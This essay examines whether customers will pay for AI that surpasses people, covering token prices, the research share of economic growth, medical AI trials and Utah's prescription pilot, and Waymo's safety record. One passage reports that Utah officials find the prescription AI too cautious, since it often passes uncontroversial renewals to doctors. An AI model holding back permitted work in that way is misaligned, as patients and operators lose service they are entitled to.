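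Over two years, the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000. The average price customers paid per token fell much less. Demirer and colleagues found it roughly stable through 2025, although the market-data company YipitData reports a 44 percent fall on OpenRouter in the second half of the year. The index score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, so customers evidently used much of the saving to buy better models.

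Usage after two model releases suggests that a better model mostly gives existing customers an upgrade, and that low prices bring in new work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its usage rose almost exactly as much as usage of the previous version fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, seemed to add new usage without taking much from other models. These are before-and-after comparisons over a few weeks, and other events could have affected them.

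Lower prices may not raise revenue, though. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host of an open-weight model cuts its price by 10 percent, its customers use about 11 percent more tokens. Its revenue hardly changes, even though some of the added usage comes from competing hosts. If every seller cuts prices, none can gain usage from the others, so total spending probably falls in the short run. Over several years, companies can find new uses for cheap tokens, which this estimate does not capture.

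### Businesses traded down in 2026

On Azure, most companies that used several models in 2025 sent more than 90 percent of their work to one model. They were probably using an expensive model for some jobs that a cheaper one could have done. In 2026 many of them began to economise.

Demand for the best models had been strong before the change. YipitData found that large cloud customers were sending more of their tokens to high-end models early in the year, while OpenRouter's average price fell about 15 percent by the end of March. In August, Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, examined the low uptake among businesses of Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model. He concluded in *Cracks in the AI thesis* that there was a limit to what businesses would pay, and that for them "more performance is not worth the price tag".

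Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September, reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent, still higher than at the start of July. Cheaper models from the same companies, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series, accounted for the growth in usage. Some employers had set these models as the default for all staff. Monthly spending per employee at the 1 percent of firms that spend most fell 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Summer holidays may explain part of that fall, and the estimate is volatile because the group has so few firms.

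Few of these businesses were turning to Chinese or open-weight models. Ramp found that at most 3.6 percent of American businesses used open-weight models. Anthropic still charged an average of 90 cents per million tokens, compared with OpenAI's 48 cents. Kharazian told Roytburg this suggested that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power", but that the advantage was wearing down.

A business that refuses Fable 5 may still want better AI. The mid-priced models of 2026 are new and highly capable, so a customer can get most of an improvement by waiting until it reaches a cheaper model. Developers then earn money from the improvement later and at a lower price, which makes an expensive training run harder to pay for. Ramp's figures also stop around the time OpenAI released GPT-6, which quickly won almost a quarter of developers' spending. Businesses will apparently still pay for a frontier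 model that they consider clearly better.

Token counts understate the importance of customers who demand the best models. In August 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that 84 percent of tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the frontier. The six models that produced most of those tokens had about 77 percent of the frontier's performance at 2.5 percent of Fable 5's price. If every frontier token cost as much as Fable 5's and every other token cost 2.5 percent of that, the 16 percent of tokens at the frontier would bring in 88 percent of the revenue. The real share must be lower, since some of the other models cost more than that, but a minority of users can clearly pay for much of the frontier.

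These records all show how buyers choose between models, but not what they would pay for AI that is better than a skilled person, because in 2025 and 2026 the models were still worse than skilled people at much of the work. A programmer who pays extra for the best model may be paying to get closer to human level, and might stop paying extra once the model is good enough.

### Ordinary work or scientific research?

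The leaders of the largest AI companies expect much of AI's value to come from science, where the value ceiling applies. Three of the five benefits Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" come from research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks of curing all diseases and "solving" energy. OpenAI's Sam Altman expects AI to spread through the whole economy as the transistor did, but he says its effect on science is likely to be larger than everything else. If they are right, the best customers for superhuman AI will be people who want discoveries that human researchers have not managed to make.

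Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on GATE, reject this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They first estimate that research accounted for about 20 percent of the growth in US output per hour of work between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year, and official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private companies. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for publicly funded research, which is a smaller activity but has wider benefits. About half of the growth came from capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment), and most of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

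The American economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a seller of AI workers has a far larger market in ordinary jobs. A company that makes a discovery also usually keeps only part of the benefit, because competitors copy the discovery and customers get lower prices, so it will pay no more for the discovery than its own part is worth.

There are good reasons to think that research accounts for more than 20 percent of growth. Erdil and Barnett consider that the data may miss some of the benefits of one firm's research to others. They reply that even if research caused all the productivity growth that labour and capital do not explain, a given percentage increase in research spending would raise output only about half as much as the same increase in labour. But their division of growth gives research no credit for capital deepening. In standard growth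 theory, firms keep adding equipment per worker over the long run because new technology keeps making it worthwhile. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, research accounts for half of the growth in technology and efficiency. If that growth also causes the capital deepening, research's share of total growth rises from a fifth towards a half.

The larger problem is that their figures describe human research, so they can't show what an economy would gain from a researcher better than any person. *GATE* doesn't answer this either, because its model leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing. The paper says this omission may make its estimates too conservative.

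Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will take over much ordinary work before it can do all of a scientist's job. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The other four involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. The classification is their own guess, but events since fit it fairly well. AI's most striking research results have come in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, and it has not replaced scientists who do experiments.

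The sales figures also support Erdil and Barnett so far, since most of the revenue comes from programming and office work. This fits the part of Bostrom's forecast in which profit drives AI up to human level, because ordinary workers' wages add up to a very large market. It gives less support to the idea that customers will pay for AI beyond that level. But developers sell the same general models for ordinary and superhuman work, so office customers may help pay for superhuman abilities they don't want, such as in mathematics.

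### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up, so it limits the value of speeding up the others. If an architect's office can draw plans in a minute but the city takes six months to approve them, the office would gain almost nothing from a system that draws them in a second.

GATE includes this effect by treating tasks as complements, so that plenty of one cannot fully replace another. One example in the documentation starts with equal amounts of labour on every task. If labour on a third of the tasks becomes unlimited and the rest stays the same, total output rises to only 2.25 times its old level. Suppose *x* is how many times more labour those tasks receive. Under the same settings,

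output = (⅔ + ⅓ × *x*^−0.5)^−2

Increasing the labour on a third of the tasks tenfold raises output to 1.68 times its old level, and increasing it a hundredfold raises output to only 2.04 times. Each further improvement in work that AI already does well adds less, so a developer may earn more by teaching AI a task it does badly. This is a reason to doubt that customers will pay much for narrow superhuman AI, unless its task is the bottleneck.

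The same formula gives a very different result when AI can do nearly every task. If AI supplies unlimited labour for 90 percent of tasks, output rises 100-fold, and at 95 percent it rises 400-fold. These figures are not forecasts, because they leave out shortages of machinery, land and energy. But they support Bostrom's expectation that improvements become more valuable as AI approaches human level, because the last few human tasks limit total output. In GATE, the gain from automating further tasks ends when no human tasks remain.

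Some bottlenecks come from laws and organisations. The GATE paper mentions rules that could reserve work for human lawyers and judges. Companies also differ enormously in how much they use the AI already on sale. Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the median firm spent $11.95 per employee on AI in July 2026. Ramp's revised figure for the top 1 percent of firms was almost $8,000. The firms do different kinds of work, which must account for some of the gap. But both groups can buy the same models, so the median firm's own procedures, data and staff probably limit it more than AI's capabilities do. A more capable model would not remove those limits unless it could also reorganise the firm.

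Research also has bottlenecks. In July 2026, Phil Trammell argued in a report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if they could not divide up their work and combine the results. A laboratory with more AI researchers than it could coordinate would gain little by adding others, but it might pay a great deal for one that chose better experiments.

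### Buyers also need an income

A product can be valuable to people who have no money to buy it. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's inability to pay ends all trade between them and far more capable AI agents.

Each agent in the model, human or artificial, holds some money and spends fixed shares of it each period on its own products and those of others. The total amount of money never changes. An agent wants the highest average benefit over an unlimited future, so it cares both about what a dollar buys today and whether that dollar will come back to it.

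Suppose agent B spends all its money on agent A's products, and A gets one unit of benefit per dollar from its own products. If A buys only from itself, it eventually holds all the money. If A buys only from B, it holds half on average, so B's products must give A at least two units per dollar to be worth buying. Cai and colleagues prove that neither agent buys from the other in any equilibrium unless both can at least double their benefit per dollar by doing so.

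The paper then considers two powerful AI agents and two humans. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either human. The AI agents therefore never buy from the humans, so any money the humans spend on AI never returns to them. In every equilibrium, the humans trade only with each other and get no benefit from superintelligence.

This conclusion depends on unusual assumptions. The benefit from a dollar's worth of each product is fixed, so humans cannot win customers by cutting their prices. In ordinary trade theory they could, and a less productive country can still sell the goods in which its disadvantage is smallest. The agents also give the near future no more weight than the distant future. A person in the model would gain nothing from spending her savings on a cure for a fatal disease, because a single purchase does not affect her average benefit over unlimited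 time. Cai and colleagues plan to add a preference for earlier benefits and a growing supply of money.

The AI agents in the model also keep what they earn and spend it on themselves. At present, the money from AI work goes to companies, which pay it to employees, suppliers and shareholders, who buy things from other people. The theorem would be relevant if AI systems came to own property and had no use for human products.

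A weaker version of the problem could arise much sooner. Workers replaced by AI lose their wages and have less to spend on AI or anything else, while the owners of AI companies and data centres receive more. Demand for better AI could still grow, but it would depend increasingly on what those owners, and the governments that tax them, wanted to buy.

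## Does medicine reward AI that outperforms doctors and scientists?

Bostrom expected customers to want better drugs from smarter machines. Medicine should be one of the best markets for superhuman AI, because even skilled doctors make mistakes that can kill patients, and many diseases have no cure. But medicine is two markets. The labour-cost ceiling applies when a hospital buys help with reading scans, while the value ceiling applies when a drug company wants a treatment that nobody has found.

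### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of AI in ordinary care is MASAI, which researchers at Lund University ran in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that method or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, so no woman got a result from the program alone.

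The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Their non-inferiority trial tested whether the rate with AI was more than 20 percent higher than the rate without it. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed, but the result is also compatible with 18 percent more interval cancers.

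AI-supported screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists, with no increase in false alarms. These percentages and the number of interval cancers (82 in the AI group and 93 in the other) imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group but missed only 11 fewer. Some of the other 65 cancers were probably found years early, which can save a life, but others might never have made the woman ill.

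Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent less reading to do. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening, and breast radiologists are in short supply. A region could justify buying the AI for the labour it saves, even if it found no additional cancers.

### Diagnosis on paper and in the clinic

AI systems now beat doctors by a wide margin on written cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO that correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. MAI-DxO has general-purpose language models act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and order tests before settling on an answer.

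*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 journal cases, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1 percent. On 325 emergency department records, which are closer to everyday work, MAI-DxO scored 80.3 percent and the physicians 46.8 percent. Both tests were simulations in which one AI system supplied the patient's details on request and another marked the answers, so nobody had to examine a patient or decide which complaints mattered.

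Another study in *Science*, by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, used the records of 76 real patients at one American emergency department. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 identified the right diagnosis at triage in 67 percent of cases, while two senior physicians did so in 55 and 50 percent. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Wei Xing points to a separate experiment on how to manage patients. Physicians scored 34 percent without AI and 41 percent with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent. Xing suspects that the doctors deferred to GPT-4. If so, a hospital gains nothing on that task by paying a doctor to check the answer, although it still needs one to examine the patient.

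Not every comparison favours AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found chatbots weak at listing the diagnoses that might explain a patient's symptoms. However, the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning and web search, so the result is a poor guide to how well the systems a hospital could buy would perform.

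Good advice may also fail to make patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor, to use patient records with or without the model's advice. Officers with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

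Failures were rare in both groups, so even excellent advice could not have prevented many. Some advice had no effect because the officers did not act on it. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most urgent warnings and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only about a fifth of the warnings in full. Officers with and without AI tested only about one in twenty of the patients they had identified as at risk of diabetes, and a more intelligent model would not have provided the missing tests.

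### Clearance and payment

Most companies that sell diagnostic software in the United States need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On 4 September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, 76 percent of them in radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). Most devices reach the list through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. In an earlier count of 1,247 devices, 96 percent had taken this route (FDA Law Blog, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). A company can therefore get clearance without showing that its program outperforms radiologists, though it can advertise a trial in which the program did.

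The list consists of tools for specific tasks. As of July 2026, the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot, a spokesperson said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The general-purpose models that do so well in diagnostic studies have therefore reached patients mostly by other routes, including as tools for advising clinicians and as consumer products.

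Clearance lets a company sell a device but does not make anyone pay for it. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for the billing codes created for medical AI. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each. More than 500 devices had clearance at the time, and few were earning much from insurers. Use has presumably grown since, and insurance claims do not show software that a hospital buys from its own budget.

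The way insurers pay explains part of the gap. Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $60 to read a scan, and $30 of that covers the radiologist's time. A program that halves the reading time saves the hospital $15. A better program that also finds one more cancer in every thousand scans could save lives, but the hospital still receives $60 a scan, so it has little financial reason to pay extra for it unless the hospital's own mistakes cost it money or the insurer rewards accuracy. A public health service has more reason, because it also pays for treatment, and cancers found early are usually cheaper to treat.

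### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*.

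Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. If AI cut their reading by 44 percent, as it did in Sweden, they would save about 16 percent of their working time. Demand for their work would have to grow by only 19 percent to use up the saving. Faster reading can cause some of that growth, since doctors order more scans when the results come back sooner.

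Hospitals would need far fewer radiologists if regulators and insurers let AI report normal scans without a radiologist. The Swedish trial did not test this, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The American figures show that the forecast was too early, but they predate the models of 2026, so they don't show that radiologists' jobs are permanently safe.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

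Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI act alone. On 6 January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a New York company whose AI system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Medical Economics (2026) reported that state officials called it the first American programme to give AI a legal role in such decisions. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4. For each group of medicines, Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 after they do. The system then works alone and refers a case to a clinician only when its rules require it.

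Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months, and that the company's doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Doctronic has since claimed 97 percent agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that they have found 13 renewals in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

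By the end of September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. The head of Utah's AI office thinks the system is too cautious because it often passes uncontroversial decisions to doctors. A more intelligent system might fix that, but it would not make up for missing information. Some of the medicines are safe only with regular blood tests, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the system can see a patient's lab results or doctor's notes.

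The pilot has barely tested demand. At $4 each, all the requests together would bring in less than $10,000. A patient pays the same whether the AI matches a doctor or outperforms one, and can't easily tell the difference.

Liability could reward a safer system, because a company that pays for its mistakes saves money by making fewer of them. That incentive is weak in Utah. When a doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain to the licensing board or claim against the doctor's insurance. Nonalgorithmic explains that when Doctronic makes the same mistake, responsibility is spread over the developer, the doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, which may make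 those remedies hard to use.

In hospitals, the doctor usually remains responsible for the decision when AI is used. This protects patients while AI is unreliable, but it also means the hospital must keep paying the doctor to check the AI, however accurate it becomes.

### What objections have changed

Utah's doctors learned about the agreement after the state had signed it. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained about this and asked the state to halt the programme. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, pointed out that patients' conditions often change between visits and that the list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, asked that physicians continue to oversee renewals. The American Medical Association, the country's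 largest doctors' organisation, raised similar concerns.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, as KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reported, but the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised to involve the board more in overseeing it and in planning others. Officials also removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah added pilots in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth in October, this time with outside evaluators. AI can now issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

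Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the AI software company Palantir. The institute's health policy director, Adam Meier, told the Associated Press that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears.

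The doctors' stated reasons and Meier's explanation lead to different forecasts. If doctors mainly fear for patients, good trial results should win many of them over. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, says he is not against AI prescribing but wants the systems to meet standards like those for human doctors. If doctors mainly fear for their incomes, their opposition should grow as AI improves. A doctor can have both motives, and the Utah dispute does not show which is stronger, because the AI there is unproven and also threatens doctors' work.

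Members of a nurses' union also protested against untested AI outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in April 2024, and in 2025 Oregon made it illegal to give an AI system the title of nurse. California's doctors won a more substantial rule through a law that the state's medical association sponsored. Since January 2025, only a licensed professional can decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary, so an insurer cannot leave that decision to an algorithm.

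Patients have had less organised influence, though many are uneasy about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment.

So far, early resistance has not stopped AI development, as Bostrom predicted. In medicine, resistance has mostly kept a professional in charge of the final decision. That reduces how much a hospital can save by using AI, and therefore how much it will pay for a better system.

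### AI designs a drug and people test it

Drug discovery has no comparable rule that a person must make the decisions. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used AI in developing rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years. One program, PandaOmics, identified the protein TNIK as a promising target, and another, Chemistry42, designed a molecule to block it, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

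The medical news site AJMC reports that the company had its candidate in 18 months and finished the first human safety tests 30 months after it began looking for a target. It then gave rentosertib to 54 patients in three dose groups and a placebo to 17. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fallen by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

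A drug that restores lung capacity would be a major advance, since patients with this disease normally lose it. But this comparison included only 18 patients on the drug and 17 on placebo, and it was too small and too short to establish a lasting benefit. The Phase 3 trial, the large test regulators normally require before approval, will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the trial on 7 July 2026. Each patient takes part for a year, so full results cannot arrive before the second half of 2027, and regulators must then review them. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company can find a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you’re moving with the speed of traffic". Even an AI that designed rentosertib in a day would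 therefore have brought approval forward by at most 18 months.

Better AI could be worth much more if it chose drugs that were more likely to work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, and companies must pay for the failures as well as the successes:

trial cost per approved drug = trial cost per candidate ÷ chance of approval

If testing a candidate costs $100 million on average and 10 percent of candidates are approved, a drug company spends $1 billion on trials for each drug that reaches the market. AI that doubled the approval rate would cut that to $500 million, so the company could pay up to $500 million per approved drug for it, and more if it also found drugs that nobody would otherwise have found. Human scientists choose today's candidates, so AI would need better judgment than theirs to be worth this much. Rentosertib cannot show whether AI has such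 judgment, because one success or failure is weak evidence of a success rate.

### Who earns the money, and what cures justify

Medicine so far pays mostly for narrow tools. Radiology programs make up most of the FDA's list, and Insilico's success would enrich a drug company with its own specialised software. General-purpose models earn little from each patient. Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of the model in Kenya at 4 cents a patient. At that price, a billion consultations would bring in $40 million, about what Anthropic earned from all its customers every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. Richer health systems could pay more per patient, but competition between models would still keep the price far below a doctor's fee. Drug research is more likely to produce large payments for general superhuman AI, if general models prove better than specialised ones at choosing targets.

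Medicine is much more important as an argument for advancing AI than as a source of revenue. Microsoft presented its diagnostic system as a step towards "medical superintelligence", and Amodei and Hassabis both offer cures as a main reason to build more capable AI. The hope of cures is also a reason not to stop at any particular level, which is what Bostrom thought would keep development going. If human scientists have failed to cure a disease, AI that only equals them may fail too, so a patient with that disease has a reason to want AI to go past human level.

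Opponents can reply that cures may not require general superintelligence. PandaOmics and Chemistry42 cannot do most of what people fear, and a government could restrict frontier models while leaving such programs alone. This reply is convincing for rentosertib but weaker for diseases whose biology nobody understands, where a breakthrough might need an AI that can reason across many fields and plan its own experiments.

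A pause in AI development could still harm patients, even though drug trials are slow. If a cure depends on a model that arrives a year late, the cure also arrives about a year late, and some patients die in the meantime. But slow trials do weaken the promise that superintelligence would cure diseases soon after its arrival. They also leave time to check a drug before millions of people take it, whereas a company can release a frontier model worldwide within months of training it. People who think such a model could endanger everyone may accept later cures in exchange for similar checks on AI, while those who think the danger is small will give more weight to the patients who die waiting.

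## Does transport reward driving better than people can, and who resists it?

A hospital that buys AI usually keeps a doctor to make the final decision, but a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) has nobody at the wheel, so its software has to be good enough to work alone. In practice, a robotaxi has to be safer than an ordinary driver to sell, even though an operator would save the driver's pay with one that was only as safe.

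More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year (Zipper (2026), *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*), and millions of drivers share the blame. If one company drove every car as well as the average person, its cars would be involved in all of those deaths. Victims would sue the same defendant each time, and a regulator could stop the whole fleet with one order. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expects society to compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, whatever the overall statistics show (Koopman). Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

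### How many miles would prove it?

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a very safe fleet needs years to prove itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its own rate is no higher:

miles needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − deaths per mile)

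A self-driving fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5 percent chance of having none. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 580 million if there are two. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet that really had 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference.

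By 2016, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 220 million (Waymo, 2026) at the end of March. The fleet was adding roughly 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in July.

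By January 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though the company was not directly responsible for either. In August a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles by the two fatal crashes and got a worse rate than the national average of one death per 80 million miles. The comparison is harsh on Waymo because when two human drivers collide and somebody dies, the national figure spreads that death over the miles of both cars, while Raifman's method counts the whole death against Waymo even if the other driver caused it. Two crashes are also compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles,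 so Waymo could be several times safer than the average driver or several times more dangerous. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in about eight years at its mid-2026 pace and sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

Researchers therefore look at injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths in the RAND figures. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Insurance claims are also common and include crashes that nobody reported to the police.

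### Waymo's record against human drivers

The largest comparison is by Waymo itself, which compares its cars with all human drivers on ordinary streets in the same five areas and adjusts for how much its cars drive in the more dangerous parts of each. Average drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Waymo had about 180, or 82 percent fewer. It had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 percent fewer than the expected 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and should have had nine such crashes at its true rate, the reduction would still be about 85 percent.

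The result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an earlier comparison by Waymo staff that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and the fleet has since driven 38 times as far.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026)). Better safety equipment therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

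The best independent check on Waymo's own figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers took the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places, which almost exactly matches the company's result (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

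For all police-reportable crashes, including those without injuries, the reduction was 68 percent overall but only 35 percent in San Francisco. The total is based on 64 crashes, so the figures for single cities are rough. IIHS also had to get the mileage from Waymo, because the law does not require companies to publish it. Waymo's competitors do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's good record is no evidence that their cars are safe.

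### What the critics dispute

Koopman points out that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles empty. A normal taxi carries its driver and, half the time, a passenger, so it averages 1.5 people. A robotaxi averages 0.5, so a crash is less likely to hurt somebody inside it. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on how many people are in the car, also fell by 82 percent. Waymo also injured far fewer people outside its cars, with seven pedestrian crashes where average drivers would have had 93.

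Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, objects that most of the driving was on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The comparison group drove on similar streets, so his objection does not weaken the result for city streets, but it leaves the question open for motorways. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how often remote staff help the cars. If they help often, people deserve part of the credit for the safety record. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited the remote assistance and found that it met industry standards. Liu and Koopman also warn that each software update changes how the cars drive, so an old safety record may not apply to the cars on the road today.

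Whether Waymo is superhuman depends mostly on the comparison group, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, whereas narrow superhuman AI has to beat the best people. According to the RAND study, alcohol was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. Removing every such crash would cut the total by at most 53.5 percent, well short of Waymo's reductions. This is a rough test because the shares may differ for injury crashes, but it suggests that Waymo is safer than a typical sober and attentive driver on the streets it serves. Whether it is safer than the best professional drivers is unknown. Waymo says that it cannot compare its cars with taxi drivers because no suitable public data exist.

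In July 2026 a group at Hunter College and the campaign organisation Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. They based this on three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 in the New York fleet. They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data (Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*).

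### What passengers pay for

On 1 September 2026 Waymo was selling driverless rides in 13 American metropolitan areas. Bloomberg estimates that it had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The industry group NetChoice says Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as two years earlier.

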